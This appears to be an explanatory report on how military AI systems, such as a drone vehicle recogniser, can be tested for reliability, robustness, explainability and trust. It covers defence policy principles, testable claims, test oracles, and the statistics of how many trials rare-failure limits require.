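# Verifying reliability, robustness, explainability and trust in military AI systems

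## What these properties are and why they are hard to measure

Military AI systems do work that trained people used to do, such as finding vehicles in drone footage, translating intercepted messages, steering uncrewed boats and suggesting targets. Before a force relies on such a system, somebody has to check that it has the qualities its makers promised. Four of these qualities come up often. The system should work dependably (reliability) and keep working when conditions change or an enemy interferes (robustness). People should be able to find out why it produced an output (explainability), and they should be willing to rely on it when that is justified (trust).

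Governments have written most of these promises into policy. In February 2020, the US Defense Department adopted five principles under which its AI is to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable (Lopez, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, 2020). NATO followed in 2021 with six, including reliability as well as "explainability and traceability". It kept all six in its revised strategy of July 2024 and called for alliance-wide arrangements for testing and verifying AI. The UK Ministry of Defence set out its approach in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). Kainos, a contractor that helps the ministry apply its principles, lists them as human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. "Understanding" covers much of what others mean by explainability.

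The American principles remain in place, but the department, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, issued a strategy in January 2026 that puts speed first. Its section on responsible AI, quoted by Defense One (2026), is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), still treats the 2020 principles as the basis of the department's approach. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also surveyed officials on ten AI projects. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten reported requirements that did not align with the department's own tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Some of the projects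 were at an early stage, which may partly excuse these shortcomings.

### Written rules and learned behaviour

A programmer writes ordinary software as a series of instructions. For example, an artillery computer takes in distance, wind and air pressure and applies equations the programmer wrote. If the shells land beyond the target, an engineer can read the code, find the faulty line and correct it.

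A machine-learning system, by contrast, learns from examples. To build a hypothetical vehicle recogniser for a surveillance drone, developers collect thousands of aerial photographs, and people label each one "tank", "truck", "bus" or "nothing". The developers then run the photographs through a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. After a wrong answer, a training procedure shifts the parameters slightly to make the answer less wrong. After enough rounds, the model labels most of the photographs correctly, though nobody has written down what a tank looks like. What it has learned about tanks is stored in its parameters. Computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), and these generally have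 no straightforward meaning in terms of the model's inputs and outputs.

No line of code states what the recogniser should do with a tank under a tarpaulin, so an engineer has no line to correct when it labels the tank a bus. Older AI that follows hand-written rules does not have this problem, and the department's testers regard such AI as "just software". The problem also affects the certification of learned models. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, point out that existing safety standards offer no way to reason about learned functions that nobody specified.

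### Testing, checking and proving

Test and evaluation means collecting evidence about a system's behaviour and judging it against stated criteria. It includes verification, which checks that the system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that the specification fits the real need. Suppose the specification requires the recogniser to identify nine out of ten tanks in full daylight, and it does. The recogniser passes verification, but if the unit that receives it flies mostly at dusk, it fails validation, and more daylight testing will not reveal the fault.

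Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a precise specification for every input in a stated set. Testers try only some inputs and have to assume the rest are similar. A proof is possible only if someone can write down both the set and the specification. For example, a proof might show that changing the brightness of a given photograph by up to two per cent never changes a classifier's label from "tank" to "bus".

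Testers can aim to test a gearbox or radio comprehensively by trying settings across its whole range and assuming that nothing strange happens in between. The US Defense Department has concluded that this is no longer feasible for many AI components, and its guidebook gives five causes. Model outputs are unpredictable in practice, and small changes in input can alter them. Some models are complex and opaque. The parameter spaces have too many dimensions to cover. Outputs depend on the training data in complicated ways. Developers also change these systems quickly, so test results become outdated. Testers therefore can no longer generalise with confidence from the tests they ran to the uses that matter.

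### The four properties, and why no instrument reads them

Testers can weigh a drone on a scale and find its range by flying it until the battery runs out, repeating the flight a few times in different winds. Physical performance can change abruptly under some conditions, but engineers usually know from physics which conditions to test. The Defense Department's example is the speed of sound, near which aircraft and shells behave very differently. For most machine learning, no theory predicts where such changes will occur, and poor performance may be scattered among ordinary conditions instead of occurring at the extremes.

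With that contrast in mind, the definitions are these.

- Reliability is the probability that a system does what it should over a stated number of uses in stated conditions. Those conditions are the operating conditions: the declared range of settings, inputs and uses for which somebody makes the claim. Engineers use the term operational design domain.
- Robustness is how well performance holds when inputs change, whether by accident or because an enemy chose them. "Robustness to attack" means only the case with an enemy in it.
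- Explainability is the degree to which people can get a true and useful account of why a system produced an output.
- Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, and so a fact about the person. Trustworthiness, the degree to which the system deserves that reliance for a stated use, is a fact about the system and its use. Trust is calibrated when the two match, so that people rely on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong.

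Testers cannot observe any of these properties directly, so they count something else, called a proxy measure, and infer the property from it. Suppose the recogniser labels 950 of 1,000 test photographs correctly. The figure of 95 per cent measures how well it did on those photographs, but testers can only infer how often it will be right next month, over a valley that no one has photographed. Trust also has proxies, such as the share of the recogniser's labels that operators accept, but an operator may accept labels out of trust, haste or boredom.

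### Three separate difficulties

Reliability and robustness concern how a system behaves in cases that nobody has observed. This is also true of a rifle, but a rifle tested at two temperatures will behave much the same at temperatures between them. The usual methods for designing experiments depend on this smoothness. The Defense Department warns that, when applied to learned models, these methods tend to overestimate how predictable the system is and to miss its worst behaviour. Another difficulty is distribution shift, where the inputs a system receives in use differ from those it was trained or tested on, as when an image recogniser trained on summer photographs has to identify objects in snow.

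Better tools can do much to narrow the gap between test conditions and battlefield conditions, but they will not close it. Search programs can look for inputs that fool the model, simulators can supply weather that is unavailable during testing, and formal verification can in some cases bound the worst error within a stated set of inputs. But somebody still has to specify that set, and nobody can list everything a camera will encounter on a battlefield.

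Explainability and trust are also hard to measure because they depend on the person as well as the machine. A coloured overlay marking the parts of a photograph that most influenced the label "tank" may be informative to an engineer but useless or misleading to a tired operator with four seconds to decide. An image recogniser therefore has no single explainability score. Tools could check whether an explanation accurately describes the model's computation, but its usefulness depends on who reads it. Trust varies between crews, and a single operator's trust changes after the system's first bad mistake. Researchers can measure trust by including people in trials, but they must repeat the trials when the people or the task change, even with better instruments.

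Official sources also define these terms differently. NATO lists safety, security and robustness under reliability. The British principle of reliability requires systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure", so "reliability" names both the principle and one of its requirements. *Reliability for AI in UK Defence*, a training card written with the defence ministry's research laboratory, defines robustness as the capacity to handle situations outside the intended design without failing catastrophically. The US guidebook's standard for robustness is no "unacceptably poor performance", whatever the input or mission. *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), from a working group of the European Defence Agency, defines robustness as maintaining the intended level of performance "under any circumstances".

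The same system can be robust under one of these definitions but not under another. Suppose fog rolls in, and the recogniser stops labelling and alerts its operator. It is robust by the British card, because it met conditions outside its design and did nothing catastrophic, but not by the European definition, because it no longer performs its task. Whether it is robust under the American definition depends on whether that mission can accept having no labels.

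Officials also keep introducing new terms. The January 2026 strategy made "objectivity" a primary criterion for buying AI models and gave officials 90 days to produce benchmarks for it. A commentator in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* asked what objectivity could mean when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends which targets come first. No measuring tool can settle that kind of question, but the parties to a contract can remove the difficulty for that contract by agreeing on one definition. In principle, this makes it the easiest of the three difficulties to remove, though so far each official body has preferred its own wording.

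### An official list of measures

The European working group's document of 9 May 2025 is a good guide to the state of practice because the group tried to attach a measure to every property it defined. Of the 47 entries with definitions, 15 are marked "METRICS: None".

| Property | Measure that the working group gives |
|---|---|
| Availability | Mean time to failure ÷ (mean time to failure + mean time to recovery) |
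| Reliability | Five tests, with no rule for combining them |
| Robustness | Measure delays, errors and deviations; introduce errors; simulate attacks |
| Explainability | How relevant the information is to a preset list of questions |
| Predictability | None |
| Autonomy | None |
| Trust | No entry |

Availability is an example of a well-defined measure. If the drone runs for 90 hours on average before it fails and takes 10 hours to return to service, its availability is 90 ÷ (90 + 10), or 0.9, and two testers with the same logbook will get the same number. The formula suits equipment that breaks and is repaired. But software does not wear out, according to the US guidebook, and the errors of learned models are unpredictable in both timing and size, so the same calculation is not adequate for measuring reliability.

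For reliability, the working group proposes testing five things: performance on data like the training data, performance on data that differs somewhat from it, the ability to detect data that is entirely different, the accuracy of the model's stated confidence, and resistance to inputs altered by an attacker. It cites a Georgetown University article, "Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability", as the source for these tests. The tests are sensible, but they don't show a buyer how to decide which of two image recognisers is more reliable if one scores higher on familiar photographs and the other is better at flagging unfamiliar ones.

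The count of 15 properties without a measure needs careful reading, because it includes some for which few people would expect a number, such as sovereignty and "function gain", meaning that AI adds something to an existing function. The other gaps include hardware capacity, sustainability, AI self-protection, level of autonomy for weapons, certification, observability, recognition, reusability, usability, quality and causality. Several properties that do have a measure have very little of one. The entry for bias is "Use a statistical approach", and the entry for accountability is a pointer to related research. The missing measure for predictability matters most. The working group defines predictability as what lets people make reliable assumptions about a system's output, which is close to the whole purpose of verification, and the US guidebook ties it to both safety and airworthiness certification.

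### What defence adds

A hospital that buys diagnostic software faces all of the problems above, but armed forces also face an enemy who adapts. NATO expects hostile states and other groups to exploit defects in its members' AI. If the recogniser depends on the outline of a gun barrel, the enemy may find out and start covering barrels. Last year's test results would then no longer show how well the recogniser works against that enemy.

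Data is scarce and often secret. The enemy's newest vehicle has the fewest photographs, and security rules may keep developers from seeing them. Sometimes no one knows what was under a camouflage net, so testers may lack a test oracle, a means of knowing the correct output. Commercial secrecy further limits access to data. The US guidebook cautions that traditional contracts may not give the government any access to a supplier's training data.

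These properties are also hard to measure because nobody can rehearse a war. An exercise can include smoke and jamming, but it cannot reproduce what the British training card, after the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, calls friction, the combination of bad weather, misunderstanding, broken equipment and human error that makes simple things hard. AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps using tools and memory, are even harder to rehearse because each step changes the situation for the next. Sofia and colleagues argue that enemy action and field conditions undermine any argument for a system that rests on testing alone. This has led to interest in the assurance case, a structured argument that uses several kinds of evidence to show that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

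Errors by a military AI system can have severe consequences, and so can switching it off. A labelling error that would be a nuisance in a photo album may kill a bus full of people, so even failures too rare to show up in an ordinary test matter. The standard remedy in civilian safety engineering is to switch the system off when in doubt, but in military use that can lose the mission or the ship. The UK Ministry of Defence gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons, where the ship's defences may have to open fire faster than any person could react. Such defences have to be checked beforehand.

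## Turning a property into a claim that can be tested

If a contract requires only that a system be "reliable", no test result can show that the supplier has broken it. The supplier can always answer that the conditions were unusual, or that the failures were not really failures. Official definitions do not settle the matter. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure" for a given time under given conditions. The researchers behind CSET's *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability* point out that somebody still has to decide what "perform as required" means and which circumstances are relevant. (CSET is Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.)

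A tester's first job is therefore to replace a word such as "reliable" with a claim that evidence could refute. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that justified confidence in a system needs a claim, evidence, and an argument connecting the two. They warn that without a claim, testers collect unfocused data that satisfy a process but don't help anyone judge the system.

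Suppose the vehicle recogniser discussed earlier runs on video from a surveillance drone and labels every vehicle either military or civilian. An analyst on the ground sees the labels and decides which vehicles to report. The buyer's first draft of the requirement is "it must be reliable".

### From a word to a number

The buyer first defines what the system does and what counts as doing it once. For the vehicle recogniser, the buyer counts vehicles rather than video frames, and the recogniser gets a civilian vehicle wrong if it ever shows the analyst a military label for it. If testers counted frames, a bus labelled as military for ten seconds would barely affect the error rate over an hour of correctly labelled parked cars. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) also advises buyers to define which decisions belong to the system,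 and to state what it must do but not how, unless the method itself matters. A requirement to "find the gun barrel", for example, would tie the supplier to the way a person does the job.

The buyer next defines the operating conditions. If these are "by day and at dusk, in the named region", the buyer also has to specify when dusk ends (perhaps when the sun is six degrees below the horizon), how high the drone flies and which camera it carries. Planners can leave much of this unstated when people will do the work, because people infer it, but the Department of Defense warns that planners have to write it down for autonomous systems.

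If the recogniser labels a military vehicle civilian, a target may be lost, but if it labels a civilian vehicle military, people may be killed. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI, defines accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions over a dataset. This measure counts both errors equally. If the drone films 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military, a recogniser that labels every vehicle civilian is 99 per cent accurate but finds none of the military ones.

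The buyer therefore focuses on one error, labelling a civilian vehicle as military. The useless recogniser never makes that error either, so the claim needs a second requirement, such as finding at least 90 of every 100 military vehicles. Testers call the share of military vehicles found the recall.

An error rate also depends on its denominator. At 1 error per 1,000 civilian vehicles, the 9,900 civilian vehicles produce about 10 false military labels, next to 90 correct ones, so one in ten of the military labels on the analyst's screen is wrong. The share that is right, here 90 per cent, is called the precision. In a quieter district with only 10 military vehicles among 10,000, the same recogniser produces about 9 correct military labels and 10 false ones, so more than half are wrong. The buyer writes the claim per civilian vehicle because that rate does not change with the mix of traffic,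 but the analyst will also need the precision.

An average error rate can also hide failures in the cases people care about most. If one civilian vehicle in 2,000 is an ambulance, the recogniser could label every ambulance military and still meet a limit of 1 error in 1,000. Developers normally want data that are statistically similar to what the system will encounter in the field. The US Department of Defense cautions that such data are not enough, and may be counterproductive, when a mission depends on very rare events. Ambulances therefore need a separate claim and a test set that contains a much higher proportion of them than real traffic does.

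The threshold is a judgment about how many errors the mission can tolerate. If the drone passes 2,000 civilian vehicles a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means about two false military labels daily, which an analyst could check by hand. Twenty might be too many. Comparative requirements such as "detects targets as well as humans" often tempt buyers but are ambiguous. The US Department of Defense notes that this could mean matching the best human or the average one, matching peak or average performance, or merely being less likely to do badly. Human performance at these tasks also varies a great deal, so it does not provide a fixed standard. Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, a briefing on the department's AI guidebook, call such requirements "problematic".

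Finally, the buyer has to set the largest acceptable chance that a poor recogniser passes the test by luck. Let p be the probability that the recogniser labels a civilian vehicle military under the stated conditions. The claim is that p < 0.001. "Shown at 95 per cent confidence" means that testers use a pass mark which a recogniser with p of 0.001 or more would reach at most 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that the recogniser has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough. Such a test takes thousands of vehicles.

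The requirement that the system be reliable has now become a testable claim that, by day and at dusk in the named region, it labels fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles as military. Tests must support this claim at 95% confidence.

### Knowing the right answer

Counting errors requires a test oracle, which supplies the true labels. Testers could park known vehicles on a range, which makes the labels certain, but these will mostly be their own army's vehicles with cooperative drivers. They could ask experts to label real footage, but the experts see the same blurred pixels as the recogniser. They could also send somebody to check the vehicles in person, which works for those within reach.

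The oracle has to be considerably better than the system it checks. Suppose experts serve as the oracle, and five of every 1,000 vehicles they call civilian are really military. A perfect recogniser labels those five correctly, but the testers record five errors, so it fails a test that allows only one error in 1,000. It is harder to notice when the testers record a wrong label as correct, which happens if the experts and the recogniser both mistake an army lorry painted white for a civilian one.

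Sometimes the category itself is unclear. A pickup truck may count as military when it carries armed men to a checkpoint but not when it carries melons the next morning. The buyer has to write a rule for such cases and give it to whoever labels the test footage, because better cameras cannot settle them. Defining the right output is even harder for AI agents, since it may be a whole sequence of actions.

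Two techniques help when testers are unsure of the correct answer. Differential testing, which the Department of Defense lists as an option for operational testers, runs similar systems on the same input and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault. It cannot show which system is wrong, and it misses mistakes the systems share, as two recognisers trained on the same photographs will tend to do. *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), suggests using a model's results to find errors in the labels it is scored against. This is sensible but easy to abuse, because if reviewers recheck only the cases where the recogniser disagreed with the label, corrections can only raise its score. They should also recheck a random sample of the agreements.

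### Where "explainable" and "trusted" get stuck

The same procedure runs less smoothly on the other promises.

| Part of the claim | "Reliable" | "Explainable" | "Trusted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Label each vehicle | Show the analyst why a vehicle got its label | Give labels on which the analyst will rely |
| Operating conditions | Day and dusk, named region | The same, plus who reads the explanation and how fast | The same, plus which analysts and how experienced |
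| Error that matters | Military label on a civilian vehicle | An explanation that is false, or true and useless | Accepting a wrong label or rejecting a right one |
| Threshold | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | No agreed scale | A higher score may be worse |
| Confidence | 95% | 95%, once there is something to count | 95%, once there is something to count |
| Test oracle | The vehicle's true identity | No independent record of the model's reasons | The true identity, plus what the analyst would have done alone |

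"Explainable" is hard for a buyer to test because explanations have no oracle, meaning a source of correct answers to check them against. Testers can find out what a vehicle was, but nobody keeps a separate record of why the recogniser chose its label. They can instead test a claim about the analysts who use it, such as "after seeing the highlighted image, analysts correctly predict in nine cases out of ten whether the label is right". Evidence could refute this claim. However, the claim is only about what analysts can predict, so a false explanation that happened to accompany correct labels would pass.

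Most properties can be tested against a minimum level, but this doesn't work for trust because more trust is not always better. An analyst who accepts 99 per cent of a recogniser's labels when only 60 per cent are right trusts it too much. It is better for the buyer to ask for calibrated trust and set two limits, one on how often analysts reject right labels and one on how often they accept wrong ones. A recogniser that meets its own claim produces few false military labels, so a trial may have to plant some to measure how often analysts accept them, and analysts who discover this may change how they behave.

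Trustworthiness is easier to specify than trust. Jordan and Sparrow say a model is trustworthy if it dependably does its job well, doesn't do undesirable things, and is used correctly by the people who work with it. Measuring the recogniser's recall and its false military labels covers much of the first two parts. Testing correct use requires people in the trial, and the result may hold only for people like them.

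Official requirements have not overcome these obstacles. The Department of Defense tells operational testers to evaluate interpretability, meaning how well people can understand the model's decisions, and whether there is confidence between user and system, but it sets no threshold for either.

### Narrow claims and the claims commanders want

A commander will want to know whether the recogniser works in other conditions, perhaps next week, at night and in another province. The claim covers only day and dusk in one region, and the evidence seldom supports a wider one. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that, for AI agents, they cannot support broad claims about how a whole system behaves. Narrower claims, such as those limited to a bounded set of missions, remain possible if the methods mature. The recogniser is simpler than an AI agent, but a wide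 claim about it would also cover conditions nobody tested.

Narrowing a claim also creates problems. A buyer could restrict the recogniser to clear noon skies over one airfield and have strong support for the claim, but no unit would have any use for the recogniser. People also tend to drop the restrictions as they report the result up the chain of command, so "passed in the named region by day and at dusk" becomes "passed".

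The Department of Defense describes engineers trying to specify that a robot arm should avoid objects while it grasps a tool. They may write "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool", which contradict each other because the tool is an object. If they list the objects to avoid instead, the list will miss anything that enters the workspace later. If they delete the behaviour as untestable, the remaining requirement is too general to guide the designer. A usable claim needs a level of detail between these, and finding it takes someone who knows autonomy and someone who knows the mission.

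Buyers also have to decide whether a claim should cover a component's accuracy or its effect on the mission. Testers can measure the recogniser's error rate cheaply and repeatedly in a laboratory, but the force wants better reports and fewer attacks on the wrong vehicle. Participants in a 2021 workshop argued that speed and precision are often not the measures most relevant to mission success, according to *Should you Rely on That AI?*, from ARLIS, a University of Maryland research laboratory. They recommended measuring "what should be measured" even when it is hard. But mission results also depend on the weather, the analyst and the enemy, so a claim about them needs many expensive trials, and a failure is difficult to trace to the recogniser. The practical course is to write both claims and test the link between them by checking whether analysts with the recogniser report more accurately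 than analysts without it.

### When the score rises and the property does not

Once a claim includes a number, people try to improve that number. CSET's article describes a Stanford study that tested ways to do this. The researchers scored more than 500 image models on five measures of reliability, using three tasks: recognising animal species, classifying cancer in medical images and identifying land use from satellite images. Almost every change they made in training improved only one of the five measures. For example, adding slightly edited copies of the training images helped with data that differed a little from the originals, but did not clearly improve the accuracy of the model's stated confidence or its ability to spot unfamiliar data.

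The exception was pre-training, in which a model first learns from a large and loosely related set of data. It raised the combined score by more than 10 per cent but slightly reduced accuracy on familiar images. So a proxy measure can reflect a deeper property. But CSET infers from the other results that properties nobody measured, including performance in the real world, may not have improved.

The study is a few years old and covers only image models, but newer work has similar findings. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) evaluated 14 models with twelve metrics covering consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and reports that reliability barely improved over 24 months of model releases while accuracy rose. Measures of maturity have a similar weakness. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) notes that a model can reach level 7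 on the Pentagon's technology readiness scale, meaning a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs outside its training data.

Verification can also fail before anyone measures anything. Engineers write down the specification for ordinary software, either as the output required for each input or as the rules the program must follow. Developers of a learned model instead choose the data and a training objective, which only imply a specification. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, ask, "without an explicit specification, what does one validate or verify against?"

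If the people who label the training photographs mark every olive-green lorry as military, the recogniser learns that unintended rule, and testing it on photographs labelled by the same people won't expose the error. Both the model and the test labels will then class a farmer's army-surplus lorry as a military vehicle. The written claim protects against this only if testers label their footage by a written definition of "military vehicle" rather than by the original labellers' habits. The Department of Defense also requires an independent test dataset that shares no instance with the training data, includes unfamiliar examples and stays hidden from the developers. Kroll and Berzins see promise in stating bounds within which any learned behaviour would be safe, though the assumptions behind such bounds are hard to validate.

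### What US guidance asks for

American testers have long had to make sure that requirements are testable. For AI, the US Department of Defense also has them consider whether a test programme would be feasible and affordable, because small changes in conditions can produce large changes in results. A limit of 1 in 1,000,000, for example, would be testable in principle, but no drone unit could film enough vehicles to test it. The department's guidebook on autonomous systems adds that requirements should reflect the minimum capability needed, and that someone should check them for conflicts and record the operating constraints they depend on.

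The department says quantifiable metrics for its ethical principles "are not well established". Its rule that commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" also still has to be turned into a testable hypothesis. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that policy offices and engineers work together to translate words such as "equitability" into performance parameters that testers can assess.

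On 15 January 2026, a new requirements process replaced the one the AI guidebook refers to, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. The manual on operational testing was still on the department's official list in July 2026, with no recorded change. The manual requires test strategies to include accuracy, precision and recall, and to explain how testers will derive further metrics for the mission. It does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

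A programme office may not find all this in one place. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced a hypothetical AI programme through the planning steps of the Pentagon's main route for buying software. They found that AI-specific controls, such as those on data origin and human oversight, are mostly in supplementary documents. Offices therefore rely on their own, inconsistent interpretations.

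CNAS also urges programme offices to keep revising their key metrics with testers and operators, because technical measures may not track operational performance. After a week, for example, an analyst might point out that false labels on buses matter far more than those on tractors, which nobody in the laboratory had considered. The US Department of Defense expects programmes to accept a shortfall on one threshold where better performance elsewhere preserves the mission. Both practices are reasonable, but they also make it easy for a struggling programme to weaken a claim instead of meeting it. It is safest to revise claims freely during development and settle the wording before testers open the independent dataset. If a programme can relax a limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 300 after seeing the results, evidence can no longer refute the claim.

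## Estimating reliability from test results

The buyer's claim is that the vehicle recogniser labels fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles as military, and tests must support this at 95 per cent confidence. Testers can work out how many vehicles they need with a short calculation, but it relies on assumptions that often don't hold in military testing. For very rare failures, the number of vehicles needed is also more than any test programme can reach.

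### The number of error-free trials

As before, p is the chance of a military label on a civilian vehicle. The recogniser gets one vehicle right with probability 1 − p and, if the vehicles are independent of one another, n vehicles in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A recogniser that only just fails the claim has p = 0.001 and may pass at most 5 per cent of the time, so 0.999ⁿ must be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

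n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) = −2.9957 ÷ −0.0010005 = 2,994.2

The test therefore needs 2,995 civilian vehicles, and the system must not label any of them as military. For small p, the number needed is very close to 3 ÷ p, so a limit of 1 in a million takes about 3 million vehicles. A drone that passes 2,000 civilian vehicles a day would film 2,995 in a day and a half, but it would need four years to film 3 million, and somebody would have to confirm what each vehicle was.

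A recogniser that is good enough can still fail a test that allows no errors, because a single error is enough to fail it. To allow one error, testers have to add the probability of exactly one error to the probability of none, which raises the number of vehicles needed to about 4,700. The larger test is fairer to a good supplier.

| Errors allowed | Civilian vehicles needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
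|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,700 | 31% | 92% |
| 5 | about 10,500 | 57% | over 99% |

The test that allows no errors needs the fewest trials, but it rejects nearly four in five recognisers whose true error rate is half the claimed limit. To have a reasonable chance of passing, a supplier has to build a recogniser with an error rate of about a tenth of the limit.

Testers also have to choose a row before they start. If they plan for 2,995 vehicles, see one error, and then carry on to 4,700 in the hope of seeing no more, a recogniser right at the limit has two chances to pass. Its probability of passing rises from 5 per cent to almost 8 per cent.

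### When the sum does not hold

The calculation treats every trial as independent. Suppose that testers in a hurry count video frames instead of vehicles, and collect 2,995 frames, ten from each of about 300 vehicles. If the recogniser mistakes a bread van for an armoured car in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. Statisticians describe this likeness with a correlation, which is 0 if frames of the same vehicle are unrelated and 1 if the last nine frames add nothing to the first. For groups of m trials with correlation r, they multiply the required number by 1 + (m − 1)r. Ten frames per vehicle and a correlation of 0.5 give 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The testers therefore need roughly 16,500 frames, and the 2,995 they have are worth about 545. (The formula describes the spread of an estimated error rate, so it is only a rough guide for an error-free test.)

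Counting vehicles removes this problem, but results for vehicles filmed together can still be correlated. Fifty cars filmed in one car park on one afternoon share the same light and background, and several may be the same model. Even a correlation of 0.05 within groups of fifty multiplies the number of vehicles needed by 3.45. Testers can reduce the effect by filming fewer vehicles in each place and visiting more places on more days, though each vehicle then costs more to film.

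Test conditions also have to match conditions in use. Suppose the recogniser's error rate is 0.05 per cent by day and 1 per cent at dusk. Its overall rate is the average of the two, weighted by the share of vehicles in each condition. If 10 per cent of the vehicles appear at dusk, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145 per cent. If the unit starts flying later and half the vehicles appear at dusk, the rate rises to 0.525 per cent. A drone that passes 2,000 civilian vehicles a day would then produce more than ten false military labels daily instead of about three, with the same recogniser.

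With either mix, the recogniser exceeds the 0.1 per cent that the claim allows. It would meet the claim only if fewer than about 5 per cent of the vehicles were seen at dusk, so a supplier who could choose the mix could make a failing product compliant without changing the product. The reliability of ordinary software also depends on where it is used. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, noted that an operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. An enemy who chooses the inputs makes the estimate even less dependable, because a random sample of traffic does not represent deliberate deception.

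*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) also points out that test results apply only to the version of the software that was tested. Retraining the recogniser on a few hundred photographs taken at dusk can change all its parameters, including those that worked well by day. Littlewood and Strigini argue similarly that an ordinary bug fix can introduce a new fault with no upper limit on the harm, and that the only way to become confident in the repaired program is to run it for a long time without a failure. If a programme office retrains the recogniser every month and tests it once a year, most of its evidence comes from versions it no longer uses.

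### Failures too rare to test for

In the early 1990s, the most quoted safety requirement for computers was the one for civil airliners, which allowed fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flying hours. Even at that rate, according to Littlewood and Strigini, a single system has about a 10 per cent chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many systems.

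In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long it would take to test for a requirement of this kind. Their example was a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, which would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it failed. Testing one copy would therefore take about 1.1 million years to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

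Engineers had hoped to shorten testing by using reliability growth models, which track how the failure rate falls as programmers fix faults and then extrapolate the trend. Butler and Finelli fitted one to an experimental program whose chance of failing on a given input had dropped from 98 per cent after the first fix to under 0.08 per cent after the sixth. The model predicted that 23 fixes would be enough to meet the requirement. But even if the trend held, the program would have to run for about 340,000 years to reveal the 23rd fault alone.

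Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers tend to find frequent faults early, which leaves the rare ones for later. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

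They also calculated how much confidence a failure-free test justifies. If observers who know nothing else about a program see it run for 1,000 hours without failing, they should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing. To give it an even chance of lasting a billion hours, they would first have to see it run for a billion hours without failing.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report. The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, developers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which is again 3 divided by the rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would require about 96 deaths,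 which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, and Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles of driving could settle claims about them if the self-driving cars performed perfectly. So whether testing can establish reliability depends on how rare the failure has to be. Littlewood and Strigini observed that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because protection against the enemy calls for sophisticated technology, which conflicts with the simple designs needed to protect against faults. Testing could easily verify a limit of 1 in 1,000 for the recogniser, but not a limit of one wrongful firing in a million engagements for a ship's automatic defences.

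Standards have not resolved this problem. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, where such testing is least able to show that the software is reliable enough. The standard also recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

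### Starting from earlier evidence

The figures above are mostly calculated without using what testers already knew about the system. In practice, developers will have run simulations, tested earlier versions and perhaps verified some of the code. Bayesian inference includes this knowledge in the estimate. Assessors state how probable they think each possible failure rate is (the prior), then update these probabilities with the test results. This gives them a probability that the system's failure rate is acceptably low, which an ordinary 95 per cent confidence level does not provide.

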